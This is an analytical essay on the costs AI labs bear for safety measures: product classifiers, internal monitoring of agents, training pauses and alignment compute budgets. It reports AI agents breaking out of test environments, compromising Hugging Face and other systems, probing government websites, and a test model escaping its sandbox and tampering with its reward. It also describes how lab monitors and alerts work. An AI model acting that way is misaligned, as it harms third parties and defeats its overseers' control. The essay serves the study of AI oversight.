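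Complaints and revised policies are weaker evidence than lost sales, and several things changed at once. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* says that users objected to Fable's fallbacks and refusals, its absence from most subscription plans, its price and its data retention, and that Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model, addressed many of these concerns. If customers moved from Fable to Opus 5, they may have wanted to avoid the filters or just save money, and Anthropic kept their business either way.

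Fable's lead over other models probably also helped Anthropic keep customers despite the filters. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable and Mythos set new records in areas that included software engineering and knowledge work. Customers who left because the filters gave them a weaker model in a few sessions would have had to use a weaker model all the time for most tasks. Anthropic expected so much demand that it planned to remove Fable from its subscription plans after two weeks unless it had enough computing capacity. A company in that position can lose some customers and sell the same compute to others. The filters would be a greater risk to its business if a rival offered an equally good model and had spare capacity.

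How much business a company loses over a safeguard also depends on its rivals' safeguards. If every leading company runs a classifier, a customer who switches gains only the difference between the two classifiers. Google has probes in Gemini, OpenAI has described its own two-stage filter, and The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a data storage policy similar to Anthropic's a month before Anthropic did. Customers can still leave a company because its filter is unusually clumsy, but they have less reason to leave just because it has one.

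### When safety sells

InstructGPT shows that customers sometimes prefer the safer model. People preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. If compute per token is proportional to the number of parameters, the smaller model used less than 1% as much compute per token as GPT-3. By Leike's conversion, that is a performance tax of about minus 99%. The comparison dates from 2022 and covers only the kinds of prompt that OpenAI's customers wrote, but it explains why companies didn't need to be persuaded to train their models to follow instructions.

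A safety measure that also raises a company's profits in the near term is an "alignment windfall". An AI research assistant that breaks a literature review into steps is easier to oversee than one that produces only a conclusion, and it is worth more to a scientist who has to defend that conclusion. Companies will adopt such measures without pressure. Volvo, for example, built much of its reputation on advertising how its cars protect the people inside them.

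InstructGPT and Volvo's crumple zones benefit the customer. A classifier that blocks help with chemical weapons mainly protects other people, and a customer who wants help with a chemistry assignment is affected only when it blocks the request by mistake. Businesses may still value a supplier that is unlikely to cause a scandal or lose its right to sell a model, as Anthropic temporarily did. But that benefit is indirect, so such safeguards are less likely to pay for themselves than ones that improve the answers.

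### A surcharge as two weeks of progress

The price of AI is falling so quickly that a modest surcharge may seem unimportant. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. The time it takes for this decline to cancel out a surcharge is:

years = ln(1 + surcharge) ÷ ln(13)

For a 10% surcharge, this gives 0.0953 ÷ 2.565 = 0.037 years, or about two weeks. The 23.7% overhead of the 2025 classifiers corresponds to a month, and a 1% overhead to a day and a half. Even doubling the price corresponds to only about 14 weeks.

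The decline in prices makes the safer product affordable, but it doesn't help it compete with a rival whose costs are falling just as fast. Suppose a job costs $100 with the rival's model and $110 with the safer one. After a year in which prices fall 13-fold, the job costs $7.69 and $8.46. The safer model still costs 10% more, and customers compare the prices available on the same day. At this rate of decline, the safer model reaches each price about two weeks after the rival's model, for as long as the surcharge lasts.

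Whether customers care about a 10% price difference depends on how much they spend. A freelancer who pays $100 a month would save about $9 by switching, hardly enough to justify testing another model. A company that spends $50 million a year would save about $4.5 million. Other price changes may also matter more to the freelancer. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's base price but cut the charge for reusing text the model had already processed by 75%. If that charge made up 40% of the cost of running an agent, the total would fall by 30%, which would far outweigh a classifier that added 1%.

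However, the 13-fold decline applies to a fixed level of ability, and customers who always want the best model may see no decline. They paid twice as much for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8. For them, it matters more that the safeguard has become much cheaper to run. The remaining drawback is that Fable won't do some tasks, and lower prices don't help a virologist whose questions go to a weaker model.

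## What have labs paid to oversee AI inside the company?

Anthropic reduced the compute overhead of its product classifiers to roughly 1%. OpenAI accepted a much higher overhead for its internal work. In August 2026, it estimated that monitoring its strongest models during training and testing took about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitored. It also delayed some of its most important training runs by weeks. Much of the public information about these burdens comes from OpenAI, which has published exact figures for a few and described others only as "great cost".

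Overseeing AI internally burdens labs in four ways. Monitors and tests use compute, pauses delay work, and rebuilding a test environment takes staff effort. Employees may also lose access to a model for a while, or the model may lose access to something helpful, such as the internet.

### A model that staff couldn't use

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI let some employees try a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model was valuable for research and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. But it also took unwanted actions that OpenAI hadn't anticipated in its tests, so the company paused access, according to its post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). When the post appeared on July 20, employees had been using the model again for several weeks, but OpenAI doesn't say how long the pause lasted.

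During the pause, staff turned the failures they had seen into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built the monitor that can stop a session and alert the user. They then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low severity.

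OpenAI mainly spent staff effort and lost access, some of which was not restored after the pause. It made the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Suppose the monitor wrongly stops one overnight session in 20, on average halfway through, and nobody notices until morning. The lab then loses 2.5% of its overnight work, which is tolerable, though annoying for the person whose experiment stopped.

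### Stopping research after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment during internal cybersecurity evaluations. They compromised some of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI linked the two breaches on July 20. That day it shut down the container service it used for training, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and later restored it with many more restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work.

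OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a wider stoppage. The company paused every run in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, but staff then had to decide whether each workload could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed further changes.

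OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It continued smaller runs and evaluations to test its safeguards and gather evidence that the models were aligned. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that work on customer products also continued. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that chief executive Sam Altman expected the pause to affect later releases but not the models due out soon.

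OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads into the new environments first, in line with Leike's argument. But alignment researchers still had to wait for engineers to build those environments, and they could not start an experiment on the newest model until that experiment's workload had moved.

The cost of the staff effort is hard to estimate. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says OpenAI redirected employees to security, safety and alignment, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also describes a shift of resources towards safety. The company also had to search its records for other incidents. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026).

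Experts who spoke to Forlini estimated that the compute for investigating the July incident cost $4 million to $15 million. Even the higher figure is about 0.3% of what Anthropic, a company of similar standing, spent on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. The estimate doesn't include salaries, the new environments or the delayed training, which probably cost far more.

### Where Astra's compute went

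On August 7, OpenAI applied stricter security requirements to Astra, a model it had not yet released, and paused all internal activities involving the model that didn't meet them. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a test result meant that OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model can, for example, find and exploit serious flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused this work even though Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident.

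OpenAI has published unusually precise figures for the following week. GPU capacity (the chips that train and run models) going to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The capacity going to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

These percentages are enough to work out the relative sizes. If Astra-class work had been using 100 GPUs, the other models must have been using about 293:

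| Reinforcement learning work | GPUs before | GPUs after |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 |
| Other models | 293 | 343 |
| Total | 393 | 384 |

The total fell by only about 2%, but work on Astra itself slowed much more. If progress was proportional to the number of GPUs, an experiment that would have taken one week took about two and a half weeks.

So the restriction left very little of OpenAI's hardware idle. It delayed one line of research, and researchers found other uses for the chips. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record that August, though OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown a lot since 2025. A lab can evidently pause work on its most dangerous model without halting its research overall. That makes a pause easier to accept, but it also means the pause slows capability research as a whole less than one might expect from the announcement.

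Between July 20 and August 6, more than half of the GPU allocation for Astra-class reinforcement learning went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements. These runs received more GPU time than all other Astra-class reinforcement learning combined, which is a safety tax of over 100%. However, the tax lasted less than three weeks, and the company was running much less reinforcement learning than usual at the time.

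### What the 20% covers

Before the summer, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, because it considered these the riskiest. It did not monitor every training run or every use of a model with tools. The new rules require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. They also require monitoring whenever Astra uses tools.

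OpenAI puts the cost of monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", though it says this varies substantially between workloads. At that rate, monitoring a set of evaluations that uses $1 million of inference compute would cost about $200,000.

The overhead is a smaller percentage of a whole training run, because only the model's attempts at its tasks count as inference, not the updates that follow. If the attempts take up 70% of a run's compute, a 20% overhead on them adds 14% to the total.

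For the company as a whole, the percentage is lower again. It depends on how much of all its compute goes to inference that it monitors:

overhead on all compute = 20% × monitored share

If the monitored share is 5%, the company needs 1% more compute overall, and if it is 50%, the company needs 10% more. The Next Web points out that OpenAI has not disclosed the share, so nobody outside the company can calculate the total.

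The overhead is surprisingly high for a layered system that starts with classifiers that need little compute. For instance, it would be 20% if the classifiers used almost no compute and passed on a tenth of the work, and the later investigators used twice as much compute as the work they examined. Anthropic's product classifiers need much less because they usually check a short exchange for a few kinds of dangerous content. An investigator reviewing an agent's work has to follow a long sequence of actions and decide whether the agent had permission for them.

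Using compute for monitoring lets OpenAI avoid much of the delay, because the monitors can work while the agent carries on. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. Requiring approval before every action would be safer, since a lot can go wrong in half an hour, but it would make the agent much slower. If the company has no spare chips, though, more compute for monitoring leaves less for everything else. When monitored inference and its monitors share a fixed number of chips, a 20% overhead reduces the amount of inference by about a sixth.

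False alarms add to the cost. For the most serious alerts, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. If a training run uses 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each, every idle hour wastes $30,000, but one idle hour a week is only 0.6% of the week.

A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the 20% on to customers, because the cost comes from internal research. The Next Web notes that OpenAI has to absorb it while losing money and preparing to go public. If the company takes the chips from its products, customers could still face lower usage limits or slower service.

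The company's researchers already use enough AI for the percentage to matter. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, according to OpenAI, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000. If monitoring all of it added 20%, it would cost at least $120 a day for the median researcher and $1,400 for the heaviest users. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for a human reviewer, $120 would pay for 72 minutes of review, and the median researcher's agents may produce far more in a day than anyone could read in that time.

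### The second pause and the run on hold

On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run reached an outside chatbot service it wasn't supposed to have access to. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, reviewers stepped in three minutes later, and the company ended the run after two and a half hours, according to 吴 (2026) in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*. The Chinese business newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI will not restart that run and plans a new one with more alignment training. The cost therefore includes the compute used in the abandoned run, minus the value of whatever staff learned from it.

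A few days later, OpenAI paused training, evaluations and tool use for its latest models. It had just disclosed that it was also reviewing how its agents had behaved on US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) calls this the second halt in three months and reports that the company expected to need more.

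OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on October 1, five or six days after the pause began. During the pause, it strengthened its defences and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. They also found one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use, so outsiders benefited too. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes this testing as "high-compute", but its summary doesn't give how much compute it used.

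Reuters doesn't say whether the large run that OpenAI had put on hold by August 18 was among those that resumed. If it restarted on October 1, the hold lasted more than six weeks. OpenAI may instead have replaced it with a different run, as it planned to do after the September incident.

OpenAI has resumed frontier training but no longer allows internet access during it, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The company has built offline environments instead. A model learning to do research online may have to practise on saved pages, where links never break and nothing new appears. If this makes the model worse at using the live web, both customers and the lab would bear a performance tax that compute figures would not include.

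### Anthropic loses the live internet too

Anthropic accepted a similar loss in October 2026 by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reports that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, though Anthropic considered the impact minimal.

For an evaluation, the safety tax is mostly lost information. A test on saved pages can measure whether an agent finds a particular fact, but it is less useful for measuring how the agent behaves when a real site blocks it or offers it a form to fill in. The developer learns about that behaviour later, perhaps from customers.

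Anthropic had already put considerable effort into looking for problems after they happened. 北京商报 reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity evaluations over the summer and found three incidents. The newspaper also says, without giving a source, that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused non-essential training. If the number is right and each engineer costs $500,000 a year in salary and related expenses, the move would cost about $6 million a month. Delaying the products those engineers had been working on could cost more.

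### Before or after something went wrong

Labs bore most of these costs after an incident:

| Measure | Main costs | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws its long-running model from staff | Lost access, staff effort | Unwanted actions during internal use |
| OpenAI stops research workloads and rebuilds its environments | Delay, staff effort | Hugging Face incident |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks and holds its largest run | Delay | Hugging Face incident and Astra's capabilities |
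| OpenAI restricts Astra | Lost access, delay | A test result |
| OpenAI extends its monitoring | Compute | Hugging Face incident and Astra's capabilities |
| OpenAI pauses again and takes frontier training offline | Delay, compute, lost access | September incident |
| Anthropic suspends live internet access in evaluations | Lost access | Unintended actions on real websites |

OpenAI told reporters that its August safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini. The company had already been monitoring many of its agents for months, and it had limited the use of its long-running model from the start. But it had not monitored the evaluations that led to the July incident, or some other runs in which models used tools. It extended its monitoring requirement to these only after the incident.

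Earlier monitoring would probably have cost less than the incident did. OpenAI found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Experts think the investigation used $4 million to $15 million of compute. If monitoring adds 20% to the cost of inference, that money would have paid for monitoring $20 million to $75 million worth of inference. The comparison leaves out the weeks of delay and the damage to Hugging Face, which strengthen the case for monitoring. But it also relies on hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, and a lab can't know in advance which evaluations will go wrong.

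Some safeguards would not have suited those evaluations, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to find out how capable they were. It later found that giving the models the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Adding these takes very few resources, but they might also have hidden the abilities the test was meant to measure, which a monitor that only watches doesn't do.

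Some of the missing oversight would have taken hardly any compute. One team at OpenAI noticed worrying behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know the behaviour was significant. The company has since been writing clearer rules on when employees should raise such concerns, who must respond and who can stop a run.

The September incident gives some idea of how much the extra monitoring helped. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to investigate came eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. In September, the alert took no more than 15 minutes. The September incident was also less serious and may have been easier to detect, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the extra monitoring. OpenAI still paused its most advanced training for most of a week, which suggests that good monitoring reduces the damage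 from an incident more than it reduces the delay afterwards.

Astra is the clearest example of a lab accepting a safety tax before a model does harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. For a model at the lower High level, it requires safeguards when the company deploys the model. A review that starts only shortly before release would come too late for a model that employees have been using for months.

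By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment tests and close monitoring as its safeguards for internal deployment. Reviewing a model before deploying it internally need not slow work much, because employees can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If a new model would make researchers 5% more productive, holding it back for a week loses each of them the equivalent of two hours' work. If it would double their output, they each lose the equivalent of a full week's work with the old model, so the temptation to shorten the review grows with each improvement. A review also can't replace monitoring, since OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved in ways that its existing tests hadn't covered.

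### How far this is from a 10x tax

Leike thought that a performance tax of 10x or even 100x might be acceptable for automated alignment research. On $1 million of inference, that tax would be $10 million or $100 million, compared with $200,000 for OpenAI's monitoring. Even the tests on Astra in late July, which used more compute than the other work on such models, may have been little more than a 1x tax.

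These rates apply to very different amounts of work, however. A 20% overhead on half of a lab's compute uses as much extra compute as a 1,000% tax on 1% of it. OpenAI monitors much of its capability research, while Leike was writing about alignment research that might need only a small part of the budget. OpenAI hasn't said how much of its compute it monitors, so its 20% overhead could take more compute than a 10x tax on a few alignment projects, or much less.

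The 20% therefore shows that a lab with products to sell will pay twice the rate that Leike thought might be prohibitive in a competitive market, as long as customers don't see it on their bills. These figures don't show whether a lab would pay 10x, which is 50 times as much, for safer alignment research.

Delay may have been the larger cost. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of price decline, a 44-day delay (August 18 to October 1) is equivalent to a surcharge of about 36%. This assumes that rivals don't slow down and that each day of pause postpones the release by a day. The second assumption is too pessimistic if staff use the pause for other work the release needs.

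Leike advised labs to accept high running costs and keep delays short. OpenAI's running cost was fairly modest but its delays were long, partly because it had to rush to build what it could have built earlier. The delays mainly affected the training of more capable models, though, and the company prioritized alignment work when it reopened its research environments.

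## Does competition reach into a lab's own research?

Customers never see the agents that help a lab train its next model, but if safeguards slow those agents down, the model arrives later, and a rival may already be selling a better one. This is the main objection to the idea that a lab can accept higher safety taxes on internal work. It applies to much of the work that OpenAI monitored and paused in the summer of 2026, because that work was capability research.

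### How a small lead can grow

Stix and colleagues, writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, think the competitive pressure on internal use could become very strong. Researchers do an AI company's scarcest and most valuable work. The first company to automate that work can use its models to build better ones, which then do better research, so the company furthest ahead is best placed to extend its lead.

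A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a lab takes a year to develop its first generation of models, and each generation makes research 25% faster. The lab finishes its eighth generation after about 50 months. A second lab starts at the same time but monitors all its agents, at OpenAI's 20% overhead. With a fixed number of chips, that cuts the agents' work by a sixth. If agents do all the research labour, Tadepalli's formula implies that progress slows by roughly 10%. After 50 months, the second lab has just finished its sixth generation. If models didn't speed up research, the second lab would be less than half a generation behind.

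With a 10x tax on all its agents, the second lab would still be early in its second generation. No company with a serious rival would choose that, so Leike's larger figures are realistic only for work that a lab can separate from its capability research.

The example leaves out how rivals catch up. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* notes that advances spread between AI companies through products, hires, conversations at parties and hacking. A company could slow this spread by keeping its best models to itself, and Stix and colleagues expect companies to do so more often as the stakes rise. They also warn that internal safeguards may be weaker than those on products. Safeguards often reduce a model's capability, and a company does less for its reputation by protecting a system outsiders never see.

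Stix and colleagues had little public evidence about internal systems when they wrote in 2025, and they call some of their claims speculative. One of their arguments for a "winner takes all" outcome is that a leading company can serve a large market cheaply, since GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million to train but only a few cents per query to run. This advantage helps a company only if it sells its model rather than keeping it hidden.

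### How much faster is research with AI?

OpenAI says that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents had worked fewer hours in total than its people. The company also says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

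This doesn't mean that research moves four times as fast. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI also expects compute and the work that is hardest to automate to become bottlenecks.

Anthropic's figures show a similar gap between activity and progress. According to Fudan University's summary of a company report, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026, up from less than 10% before early 2025. Engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. Yet Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The two statements are compatible. If writing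 code once took a third of the working week, doing it eight times as fast would speed up the whole job by only about 41%.

Estimates of this kind are shaky. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and its wording. METR also criticised the company for overlooking that research could accelerate a lot before AI fully automates it. By October, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

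These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much research a lab would lose by going without AI. If a lab's research is 1.8 times as fast with AI, a week without it produces about 56% of the usual work, so the lab loses a little over three days. At a speed-up of 1.2, it would lose just over one day. If AI made research ten times as fast, it would lose more than six days out of seven. The objection is therefore already substantial, and it will become much stronger if automation continues.

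### Shared agents, chips and staff

Leike's argument is about alignment research, whose results a lab can share with everyone. In principle, a lab could accept a 10x tax on alignment research and a small one on capability research, but both draw on the same resources.

Labs often use the same agents for alignment research and other AI research. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. If a lab makes its standard coding agent ask for permission more often, every team that uses it slows down. To avoid this, the lab could keep a more closely supervised version for alignment work, but then it would have to maintain two systems and make sure busy researchers use the right one.

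Chips can also be moved from one use to another. When OpenAI restricted Astra, other models took up most of the freed capacity, and the company concluded that compute "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". Extra compute for an alignment project is therefore compute that other work could have used, even if the project has no customers.

The same applies to people who can both manage a large training run and judge an alignment experiment. When they spend a week checking alignment agents, they can't spend it working on the next model.

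Sharing the results creates another problem, because if one lab spends 10% of its compute on alignment research and publishes everything, a rival can use the findings and spend the same share of its own compute on capabilities. Leike is right that the first lab doesn't lose customers when its alignment agents are slow, but it may lose them later because the compute those agents used wasn't available for capabilities. Competition therefore affects alignment research mainly through the budget. A lab can tolerate a high tax on this work if it has set aside enough compute and protects it when other teams ask for more.

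### The superalignment pledge

OpenAI made such a promise in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) within four years. It planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then scale up the work with vast amounts of compute. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years.

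The promise was smaller than it sounds, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company had secured 100 units, used 40 in the first year and then doubled its use every year, it would use 600 units over four years. The 20 units it had promised would be 3.3% of that. If it spread those 20 units evenly over the four years, alignment would get 12.5% of the compute in the first year but only 1.6% in the fourth, when the automated researcher was supposed to be ready.

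The team did not get even this much, according to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that its allocation never came close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and managers routinely turned down the team's requests for extra "flex" capacity between budgets. One source said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's questions.

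*Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, which summarises reporting by The New Yorker, puts alignment work's actual share of the company's compute at between 1 and 2 percent, often on the oldest hardware. The shortfall matters because a lab's alignment budget limits the safety tax it can bear. If the work needed 1% of the company's compute before tax, a 20% budget could bear a tax of 1,900%, a 2% budget a tax of 100%, and a 1% budget no tax.

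Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its remaining members to other parts of the company. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. The team did publish research on supervising a strong model with a weaker one, the problem that Anthropic's automated researchers later worked on. But a source told Fortune that the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

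Commercial pressure was probably not the only cause. Sutskever had voted to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, and five sources said that the team's difficulties got worse after Altman returned. Another source said the difficulties had existed from the start. With Sutskever gone, the team no longer had anyone with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Still, the case shows how easily a lab can break a promise to alignment research. The team's work had no outside customers to lose, which is supposed to be an advantage, but that also meant the team had no revenue to cite when the company allocated its chips.

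Fortune (2024) reported that more safety researchers left OpenAI that summer, including Jonathan Uesato, who had studied process supervision at DeepMind, and John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder.

### What labs have disclosed since

Few public figures exist, and they are hard to compare. Anthropic estimates that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute, but that estimate covers one week in July 2026 and includes much more than alignment. OpenAI's 20% figure for monitoring is a surcharge on certain inference and is unrelated to the 20% it promised the superalignment team.

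OpenAI still has an alignment team. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi quotes a member of the team, who posts as roon, calling it "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs" at the company. Roon gives no figure, and a large program at OpenAI could still have a small share of the company's compute. Roon says the team looks for deceptive behaviour and supervises models' reasoning, much as the original team did. Thezvi values this work but thinks it mostly helps with existing and near-future systems, and doubts it will be enough for superintelligence.

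Anthropic has been more specific about staff. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security-related work, as part of an effort that began in April. Some researchers also left their usual work on training models to help, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

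This was a large sacrifice, but most of the resources went to security, which a company that fears theft has reason to fund whether or not it cares about alignment research. The episode also shows that a lab can take resources from its products for a few months without losing its position, which suggests that it could sustain a permanent alignment budget of a few percent.

### OpenAI slows down and Anthropic says it needn't

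On August 14, 2026, Anthropic said that it wouldn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Four days later, OpenAI announced its two-week pause in training.

OpenAI's reasons came from what it had seen in its own models. Besides Astra's test result, Altman pointed to "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* also quotes him as saying that the company had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety work. The Next Web reports that he called getting safety right "more important than any company's momentum".

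Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that would require a pause. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from their known faults is low. But if a model had a severe, undetected fault that affected its behaviour everywhere, the company thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic also concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It had just raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios, but it wasn't slowing development broadly.

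The difference was smaller than it looked. On August 31, Anthropic disclosed that it had for several weeks stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) for unreleased models, and that it had paused some cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's earlier position. The pause followed incidents Anthropic had reported on July 30, so it probably overlapped with the mid-August statement. Anthropic could pause some environments and still believe that its models as a whole didn't need a pause, but outsiders would have judged the statement differently if they had known about the pause.

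Competition evidently makes a pause expensive but doesn't rule one out. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in February that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Firstpost reports. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes them as trying to look careful without slowing so much that customers move to a rival. But market pressure alone doesn't seem to explain Anthropic's position, because OpenAI faced the same pressure and was losing money, yet it kept its largest run on hold while its closest rival publicly declined to slow down. A stock market listing might even encourage a pause, since investors also dislike news that a company's models have broken into other people's computers.

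OpenAI's pause lasted only two weeks, however. A company can treat that as an emergency, but not a permanent 10x tax. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

Anthropic's silence also had a drawback. When a company pauses in secret, its rivals believe it is still racing at full speed, so the pause does not relieve the pressure on them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules on the same weekend that OpenAI published its figures on research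 acceleration.

Anthropic went further on November 30, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause sacrifices sales, but it doesn't by itself stop the company's researchers from using unreleased models, and Anthropic's staff were already using one heavily in August. Stix and colleagues had predicted that companies would withhold their best models for competitive reasons, and outsiders may not be able to tell that motive from caution.

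### Why a lab might pay anyway

Unsafe agents often harm the lab that runs them first. An agent that can change the company's code could sabotage it, and one with access to model weights could help somebody steal them. Anthropic began its security drive in April because it concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It now worries about theft, about its own models breaking out, and about attackers using its models or others to break in. These risks give even a selfish company a reason to monitor its agents. Such a company has less reason to guard against harms that would fall mostly on other people or appear only years later.

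Checks can also improve the research itself. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat, and reinstated them only after fixing them. At that rate, if every environment used the same amount of compute, a lab that spent $100 million on such training would spend over $10 million of it on faulty environments. A model learns little from broken tasks and learns to cheat from tasks that allow it, so fixing them improves training and offsets some of the tax.

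Anthropic tested how bad the second effect could get by training a model on 80 real environments where it could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The company's ordinary models did nothing as serious in the simulated cyberattack scenarios. A lab that skips these checks might have to retrain a model it hoped to sell. In February, Anthropic caught a milder problem early in the training of Mythos Preview and had to undo only three days of work.

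Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer. It was also producing new environments faster than it could check them.

Another reason to expect higher safety taxes internally is that a lab's researchers can't take their work to a rival's model as easily as its customers can. They can still avoid a restricted model by switching to another one inside the company, as OpenAI's researchers did when it restricted Astra. Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. A lab can remove these alternatives by applying the same rules to all its capable models, but it can't set the rules for its rivals' models.

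A lab can, however, lose its researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits join because of a particular responsible practice. Amodei asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down, which then tend to take more interest in it. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" but accepts that commercial competition can also produce a race to the bottom. Amodei has an interest in giving this account, but OpenAI's experience supports part of it. Several senior safety staff had left by August, and Freedman thought more researchers would have followed without the pause. Competition for staff can therefore raise the safety tax a lab is willing to accept, even though competition for customers lowers it.

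### Two kinds of developer

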